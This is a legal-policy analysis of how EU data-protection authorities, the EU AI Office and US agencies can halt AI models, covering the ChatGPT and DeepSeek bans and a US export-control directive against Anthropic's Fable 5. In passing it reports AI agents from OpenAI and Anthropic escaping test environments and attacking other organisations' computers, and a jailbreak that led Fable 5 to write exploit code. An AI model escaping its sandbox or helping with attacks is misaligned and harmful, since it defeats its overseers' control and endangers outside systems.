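The AI Act contains no express power to order interim measures against a general-purpose model. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, raised this objection to the draft regulation, arguing that the AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020 grant such powers only for AI systems. The Commission kept the interim-measures clause in the final regulation, but the recitals, which explain the other provisions, do not mention it.

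The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its basis. Article 92(6) covers arrangements for evaluations, which do not include an order to keep a model off the market. Article 101(6) covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. Interim measures under Article 5(3) come before those proceedings open, so they are hard to describe as arrangements for conducting the proceedings. The legislators also appear to have deliberately left interim measures out for models, since they wrote provisional measures into Article 79 for AI systems and gave the Commission express interim powers over online platforms in the Digital Services Act.

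The Commission's best argument is that it has an implied power to suspend a model during an investigation. Article 88 of the EU AI Act gives it exclusive powers to "supervise and enforce" the rules for general-purpose models, and it could hardly enforce them if a dangerous model had to stay on sale until the investigation ended. *Camera Care* (1980) is a good precedent. In that case the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. But in *Ford* (1984) the court annulled an interim order because it went beyond what the Commission could have required in its final decision. A developer would argue that the AI Act lets the Commission only "request" a withdrawal, so an interim order goes further than the final measure. The Commission would reply that a request backed by a fine of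 3% of turnover is in effect an order.

The developer seems to have the better case on the text, though *Camera Care* makes the outcome uncertain. Even if the Commission won, it would have trouble enforcing an interim order, because Article 101 does not list disobeying one as a ground for a fine. It would have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead.

The Commission can largely avoid the dispute by requesting a restriction under Article 93. The Act itself provides for this request, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, so the Commission would normally have to allow at least ten working days for a hearing. In an urgent case it could act first, but it would have to hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and then promptly review the measure. Article 5(3) has no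 similar safeguard of its own, and sets neither an expiry date nor conditions for lifting the order.

### Models released before August 2025

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model also counts as on the market if the developer has built it into its own product, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If the model company had released its model in June 2025, the Commission could not yet demand that it document the archive.

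The later date may also apply to newer versions of a model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. A company that lightly retrains a 2025 model every few months could argue that each update keeps the 2027 deadline.

Even after that date, the Commission's explanatory notice allows developers of these older models to leave information out of the public summary if they cannot find it despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must state and justify each gap. This is sensible because nobody had a duty to keep these records, but the Commission will find it hard to tell a company that lost its records from one that is unwilling to look for them.

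### The Code of Practice

Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. PPC Land lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that committed to it, while Meta declined. Developers that don't commit to the code must show another way that they comply.

In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to set their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable and to judge each model against them. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. This measure comes closer to a full suspension than anything in Article 93 because it includes a condition for resuming.

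Unreliable test records should count against a release, because signatories must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their evaluations. A company that cannot reproduce its own results should leave a wider margin or run the tests again. But the company makes this judgement itself, using criteria it wrote. Organisations and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results itself (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

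The Code is not law, so the Commission cannot fine a signatory for breaking Measure 4.2 alone. But it can treat the breach as a sign that the company has not met its duty under Article 55 to reduce systemic risks, and fine it for that. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take commitments under the Code into account.

### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer for model developers. One set dealt with security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another set, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not taken part in informal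 talks. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright rules.

Those companies are the closest real cases to the model company, because the Commission could see that a required document was missing. It asked for the document and has not announced any order to take one of their models off the market.

The Commission has moved a little further against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and attacked other organisations' computers. In September a spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced ones itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It sent each company two requests for information and had received the replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe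 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It asked how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93, an interim measure or a fine against any developer.

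Read literally, Article 5(3) allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so the Commission could also lose that power over the conduct in question once it opens a case. If it then wanted either company to take a model off the market quickly, it would have to make a request under Article 93.

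## How have data protection authorities halted AI systems?

Since 2023, data protection authorities have halted AI systems or their training in at least seven cases. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI, and later the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to stop processing Italians' data. Brazil's authority ordered Meta to stop training on personal data. In the other four, in Ireland and South Korea, the company agreed to stop, though in one case only after the regulator went to court. Most cases concerned companies that had not shown they had a right to use the data. Only Italy's DeepSeek order rested mainly on a failure to provide information. None of the seven cases required a company to delete or retrain a model.

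These authorities could act against the hiring company today, whereas the AI Act's duty to document its tool starts only in December 2027.

### The power to stop processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation processes personal data, which includes collecting, storing, using or sharing information about an identifiable living person. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The article sets no time limit and no conditions for lifting the measure, though any measure must be proportionate. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

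Article 5(2) of the GDPR puts the burden on the company to prove that it follows the regulation's basic principles, including that it processes data lawfully, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The hiring company would therefore have to show a lawful reason for holding the broker's 300,000 profiles. It must also tell the people in them where their data came from, which it does not know. An authority could ban it from using the profiles without proving that the broker stole them.

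However, not every missing record justifies a ban. In *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), the same court held that processing does not become unlawful merely because an organisation failed to keep the register of processing that the GDPR requires. The regulator can order the organisation to correct its records instead. If the hiring company had the broker's contract and proof of a lawful source but no register, a ban would probably be disproportionate. In fact, the company is in a much worse position because it lacks the evidence that would show whether it may use the profiles at all.

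Under the one-stop shop system, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases, and other authorities normally have to work through it. In urgent cases, Article 66 lets any authority concerned take provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. An authority that needs a final measure quickly can ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for an urgent binding decision. The Board has two weeks to decide.

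Norway used the Article 66 procedure in 2023 to stop Meta's behavioural advertising for three months, and the Board then extended the ban across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). No authority used Article 66 in the seven AI cases. Italy did not need it because OpenAI and DeepSeek had no recognised EU base when it acted, and Ireland did not need it because it was the lead authority for Meta and X. Hamburg's authority considered using Article 66 against Meta's AI training in May 2025 but decided against it, reasoning that a halt in Germany alone was the wrong way to settle a Europe-wide disagreement.

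| Case | How the authority acted | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Order under Article 58(2)(f), 30 March 2023 | Processing of data about people in Italy, and so the service there | About four weeks | OpenAI reported meeting seven conditions |
| Ireland, Meta | Request, June 2024 | Planned training on public Facebook and Instagram posts | Nearly a year | Meta changed its plan |
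| Brazil, Meta | Order under Brazil's data protection law, 2 July 2024 | Training on personal data | About two months | The authority accepted a compliance plan |
| Ireland, X's Grok | Court application under Section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, 8 August 2024 | Training on posts that X processed from 7 May to 1 August 2024 | Permanent | Nothing; X deleted the data |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Order under Article 58(2)(f), 30 January 2025 | Processing of Italian users' data | Still in force in March 2026 | Not lifted by then |
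| South Korea, DeepSeek | Recommendation that DeepSeek accepted, February 2025 | New downloads of the app | About ten weeks | DeepSeek changed its privacy policy and data transfers |
| Ireland, X's Grok Bot | Request, November 2026 | Training on other people's data gathered by an AI agent | No end announced | Not lifted |

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports. On 30 March its president alone signed an urgent order, which the full board ratified on 8 April.

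*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's four complaints against OpenAI: it had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. The order covered all of ChatGPT's processing of data about people in Italy until the investigation ended. It took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to report what it was doing to comply.

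The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, but did not order it to switch ChatGPT off. OpenAI blocked access from Italy because it could not run the chatbot there without processing what users typed.

OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and followed up with two letters. On 11 April the authority set out its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It listed nine measures and agreed to suspend the ban once OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

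- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people object to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
- show users the notice before they registered or returned;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
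- let users opt out of training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users' ages and turn away those who were too young.

Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without consent if its interest is real, the use is necessary, and people's rights do not outweigh it.

OpenAI could complete the other two measures after ChatGPT returned. It had to run an information campaign by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

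On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again the same day (ANSA, 2023). The Garante's conditions were specific, had deadlines and could be met in 17 days, which is more than most halt powers provide. But none of them required OpenAI to show where its training data came from or to prove that its past training was lawful. The Garante left those questions to an investigation that took another 18 months.

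The Garante accepted an incomplete answer from OpenAI on correcting false information. OpenAI said it was still researching how to do this and offered an email address and a request form in the meantime, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

The information campaign went much worse. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in two newspapers and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, although the order required it to agree the content with the Garante first. The Garante objected three days later. In June it found OpenAI's revised proposal, which added television and radio messages, unlikely to reach enough people. The authority had reserved the right to impose another urgent measure but didn't do so, and it was much harder to get OpenAI to act once ChatGPT was back online.

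### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

Italy's order against DeepSeek is the closest of the seven to a suspension pending a data review. On 28 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, from which sources, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked what data they had used to train the system. The companies had 20 days to reply.

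The companies behind DeepSeek replied to an inquiry from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply wholly insufficient. On 30 January 2025, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

The Garante did not have to show that DeepSeek had misused anyone's data, because the GDPR requires companies to give authorities the information they request, and an inadequate answer can itself be a breach. This rule largely solves the problem of unverifiable data, though it works less well against a company that has lost its records but cooperates fully, since that company has answered the request.

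The Garante's ban was still in place in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It can last indefinitely if the company decides that returning to Italy isn't worth the effort of responding to the regulator.

The Garante's order also did little to stop the model itself, because it bound only the two DeepSeek companies. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a free licence ten days earlier, so other companies could run R1 on their own servers and offer it to Italians.

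DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had neglected some of the country's data protection rules, and withdrew its app from South Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. Mobile World Live, relaying The Korea Herald, reported that the Commission had ordered the app stores to remove the app, but the Commission announced that it had made a recommendation, which DeepSeek accepted.

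The suspension was fairly weak. It kept new users from getting the DeepSeek app, the most convenient way to use the service, but anyone could still use the website. Existing users, whose data DeepSeek already held, could keep using the app.

The case began over inadequate information about data, but the review found evidence of unlawful use. In April the Commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data without consent to companies in China and the United States, and had sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese company. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, and the Commission recommended that it have the copies destroyed. The app returned on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

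### Brazil and Meta

Meta changed its privacy policy in June 2024 to let it train generative AI on its users' public content. On 2 July, Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to suspend this part of the policy and stop the related data processing, or be fined 50,000 reais for each day it did not comply. The ANPD used a preventive measure, a form of interim measure under Brazilian data protection law, because it saw an imminent risk of serious harm that would be hard to repair.

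The ANPD did not need a data review to establish its objections because Meta had published its plans. It objected that Meta probably had no valid legal basis, gave people too little information, made it too hard for them to object, and used children's data without adequate safeguards.

The authority refused Meta's request to reconsider but gave it a few more days to prove that it had complied. Meta then switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil, which the order had not required. On 30 August the authority lifted the suspension after accepting a plan under which Meta would notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and exclude the accounts of under-18s.

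### Requests and a court case in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It mostly uses a model that its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and aimed at changing products before they process any data.

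Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on European users' data, according to *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The advocacy group noyb then urged authorities in 11 countries to block the plan, and the DPC asked Meta to delay it. On 14 June, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024) welcomed Meta's "decision" to pause, which made clear that the regulator had issued no order. Mobile World Live quoted noyb's chair, Max Schrems, as saying that Meta had not changed its privacy policy to make the commitment legally binding.

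Meta kept its commitment anyway, resuming only in May 2025, nearly a year later, with clearer notices, better objection forms, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's outputs. The Cross-Border Data Forum concludes that these conditions differed greatly from the original plan. That is a considerable result for a request, though Meta had strong reasons to agree because the DPC could have opened an inquiry and imposed a fine.

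X had been using its European users' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) claimed that X had refused to stop or to delay the next version, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). The DPC then made its first use of Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. Unlike an Italian official, who can issue such an order alone, the Irish regulator had to convince a judge.

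The Data Protection Commission (2024) reported that the judge found the application urgent because X had introduced safeguards months after it began processing the posts and had not given them to all users immediately. She did not have to issue an order because X agreed at the hearing on 8 August to suspend its use of posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September, X made the commitment permanent, and its barrister told the court that it had already deleted the data.

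X gave this commitment, called an undertaking, to the court as well as the regulator. Breaking such an undertaking can be contempt of court, so X's promise was much stronger than Meta's. But X denied breaking the law, and the case ended before the court decided whether it had. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025.

The undertaking covered only posts from those three months, so it did not prevent a similar dispute two years later. In late October 2026, X's AI agent, Grok Bot, began collecting "third-party data" to train X's models. Third-party data is information about someone that other people share, such as holiday photos sent to a friend who uses the agent, or that the agent finds online. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X model training on data from AI agent Grok*, relaying Politico Europe, reported that the DPC asked X to stop and X confirmed that it had stopped.

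The DPC did not yet know the full facts. Dale Sunderland, one of its three commissioners, said it would keep talking to X to establish what had happened and decide what to do next. The Grok Bot case therefore resembles a suspension pending a data review, although the DPC's concern was unlawful use. Sunderland also mentioned talks with a second company, which, according to The Insider, he did not name because it had not started processing the data.

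On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their agents could read. The DPC has told companies that such training breaks the GDPR, but it did not name the companies involved, so the public can't tell which ones made the promise or check whether they keep it.

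### What happens to a model already trained

An order to stop processing personal data affects a model only where the model needs that data. The Italian orders covered the data of people using ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so they affected the services themselves. The Irish and Brazilian pauses covered only training data. Meta was still able to launch its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it resumed training on Europeans' posts.

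The authorities had no common position on whether unlawful training also makes a finished model unlawful. On the day its case against X ended, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, and the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December.

According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, or obtain it through ordinary queries. The developer needs documentation to support a claim of anonymity. If an authority cannot confirm from that documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

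The opinion then considers a model that a developer trained unlawfully:

- **The model still contains personal data, and the developer uses it.** The authority must judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the use unlawful too.
- **The model still contains personal data, and another company uses it.** That company should check, before using the model, whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The depth of the check depends on the risks.
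- **The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it.** The GDPR does not cover the model's operation, so the unlawful training does not affect it. If the company later feeds personal data into the model, the authority judges that use separately.

The EDPB also says that an authority can respond to the unlawful training with a fine, a temporary limit on data processing, or an order to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where erasing only that part is not possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. European authorities can therefore in principle reach the same result as a US model deletion order.

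An order to stop using the 300,000 profiles would not stop the hiring tool if its model is anonymous, meaning that its weights reveal nothing about the people in those profiles. The company would have to show this with tests and documentation, which it may not have kept, given that it cannot explain where it got a third of its data.

The tool also processes applicants' CVs each time it ranks them, and that processing has to be fair. If the CV tests showed that the tool discriminated, the authority could ban the ranking itself, whatever the status of the training data.

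Authorities and courts disagree about whether models contain their training data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because it breaks text into fragments and keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, a company can lawfully use a model that was trained unlawfully. But in November 2025 a Munich court found, in a copyright case brought by the music rights society GEMA, that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. If a model can contain lyrics, it can probably also contain personal data such as an address.

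Courts may also find the training lawful. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, finding in urgent proceedings that the company could probably rely on legitimate interest. An authority that wants to stop a model over its training data therefore has to show both that the training was unlawful and that this affects the model's use.

### Italy's annulled fine on OpenAI

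On 2 November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ended its ChatGPT investigation by fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not proved it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing the data. The GDPR put the burden of proving this on OpenAI. OpenAI had sent the authority a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people's rights, but the first draft dated from February 2023, nearly three months after ChatGPT's launch.

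OpenAI challenged the Garante's decision in court. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Rome court annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost jurisdiction before issuing it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The Garante had opened its sanctions case in January 2024, and the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the recognition, and it sent Ireland only the evidence on continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for the distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has made its final decision. She also noted that other authorities had sent their OpenAI files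 to Ireland.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court decided the appeal on jurisdiction alone and did not rule on the other grounds. The Cross-Border Data Forum called the fine the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch period of generative AI.

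Under the ruling, a company can move a case to another regulator by setting up an EU base during the investigation. This matters less for an urgent suspension, which takes effect before the company has time to do so. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of the 2023 ban, and its appeal did not concern the ban.

But Italy could not repeat that ban in the same way today. The judge listed Article 66 among the exceptions that let a national authority act when another country's authority is leading the case. To halt ChatGPT again, the Garante would have to show an urgent need, and its order would last at most three months unless the EDPB supported a longer measure.

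## What can US authorities suspend today?

No federal law lets an agency halt an AI system because its training data or test records are deficient. The federal government has forced commercial AI models off the market once, in June 2026, using export-control law in a dispute that was not about data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models and barred a pharmacy chain from using facial recognition, but it had to allege unlawful conduct first, and its present leadership has moved away from such orders. Federal agencies can stop their own use of AI. California and New York require the largest developers to report on safety, but neither law lets anyone halt a model. State insurance regulators come closest to a suspension pending a data review, because they can refuse a price that an insurer cannot justify.

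Perez finds that Congress has never enacted a regime for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure. Some agencies can stop AI in products they already license. The Food and Drug Administration can do this with medical devices, and California did it with Cruise's driverless cars. The hiring company needs no licence, so none of these agencies could act on its 300,000 untraceable profiles. Several bills in Congress would create a power to halt AI models, but none is law.

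### Executive Order 14,409

President Trump signed an order on frontier AI (the most capable models) on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme does not address where training data came from or whether a developer kept its test records.

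Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement alone, because it would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

But the disclaimer limits only the order's section on frontier models. Section 5 preserves any authority that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws to stop two models.

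### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, ran behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous work such as writing attack code. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government then learned of their report.

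Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

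The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown. The withdrawal affected hundreds of millions of people around the world, whereas a similar side effect of Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was limited to one country.

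Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It objected that:

- the technique was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known;
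- other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass;
- nobody had shown that the technique had led to harm;
- no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

The government gave a very different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order and had not taken the matter seriously.

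Anthropic later tested eight models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did very little to hinder attackers. The government could still have worried that a bypass that worked on a fairly harmless task would soon work on a dangerous one. It never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge how likely that was.

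The two sides disagreed about what one new test result meant, not about data quality. Neither claimed that Anthropic had trained on unlawful data or lost its test records. Several organisations, including the US government, had together spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before release.

### Did Commerce have the legal power?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such letters take effect without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

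Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations allow a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

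The weakest part of the government's case is the claim that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the technology and source code stay where they are, and the three opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Anthropic has not released its technology to anyone, because a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code.

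Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this. But according to the essay, the deemed export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for a model but not for ordinary software.

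Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might contain such information. But the letter controlled whole models and named no such items. It also covered every foreign national, so a Canadian lawyer needed a licence under a rule about military intelligence in countries like Russia.

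Commerce therefore seems to have overreached, at least on remote access, but no court decided the issue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension can easily end before a judge rules, which leaves the government free to use the same legal theory again.

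Even if the theory is sound, doubts about records would not be enough for a regulator to use it. Commerce would have to connect the missing records to national security or foreign military intelligence, which it could not do for a hiring tool. It might be able to do so for a frontier model if the developer had lost the tests showing that the model could not help attack power grids. The licence requirement would then be based on the model's likely capability, and the lost records would only make that capability harder to rule out.

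### How the models came back

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored that model for some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests, which an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. He listed three promises by Anthropic in a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic promised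 to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these "and future models", and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

Perez sees some merit in the episode because access returned in stages and on the basis of evidence. But nobody had published the conditions beforehand. Italy's authority gave OpenAI a written list of conditions within two weeks of the ChatGPT ban, whereas Anthropic had to work out which report had worried the government and then negotiate.

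Because no conditions were published, we also can't tell what ended the suspension. It may have been the classifier, the promises or the company's improved relations with the administration. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), but he did not say what the test for approval was. The promise about future models went well beyond the flaw that Amazon had reported, and a company with its best product offline is in a poor position to refuse such a demand.

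Publishing a working bypass would help attackers, so the government had good reason to keep the technical details from the public for a while. But that does not justify withholding them from the developer, which needs them to fix the problem, or hiding the standard that the repaired model has to meet.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the directive. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours regulation, said officials should not make such decisions "impulsively", according to an AFP report in Japan Today.

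The directive changed how other developers behaved. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because each developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

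The government may well use the power again. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably impose export controls on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Cato objects that there is no published threshold for what counts as failing to cooperate.

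### Federal Trade Commission orders

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. It cannot suspend a product on its own while it investigates, but it can ask a federal judge for a temporary injunction. It can also order a company to change its conduct after a hearing or, far more often, in a settlement.

Mintz (2024) describes how the FTC developed its model deletion orders after the Cambridge Analytica case. In 2021 the agency used one against Everalbum, a photo app that had kept pictures from people who had deactivated their accounts. The company had 90 days to destroy any model built even partly on those pictures. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that a model is a product of its training data, so a company that deletes only the photos still benefits from having taken them.

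In December 2023 the FTC went further and banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid had used it in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or accused customers the system had wrongly matched. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had filled its database with poor-quality images. The order required the company to delete the images and the models built on them. If Rite Aid used the technology again after the ban, it would have to test the system regularly and stop if it could not control the risks.

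The Rite Aid order included a duty to test, a halt and terms for resuming use, which is most of what a suspension needs. But Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, more than three years before the order. It closed its last stores in October 2025, so it will never use the terms for resuming.

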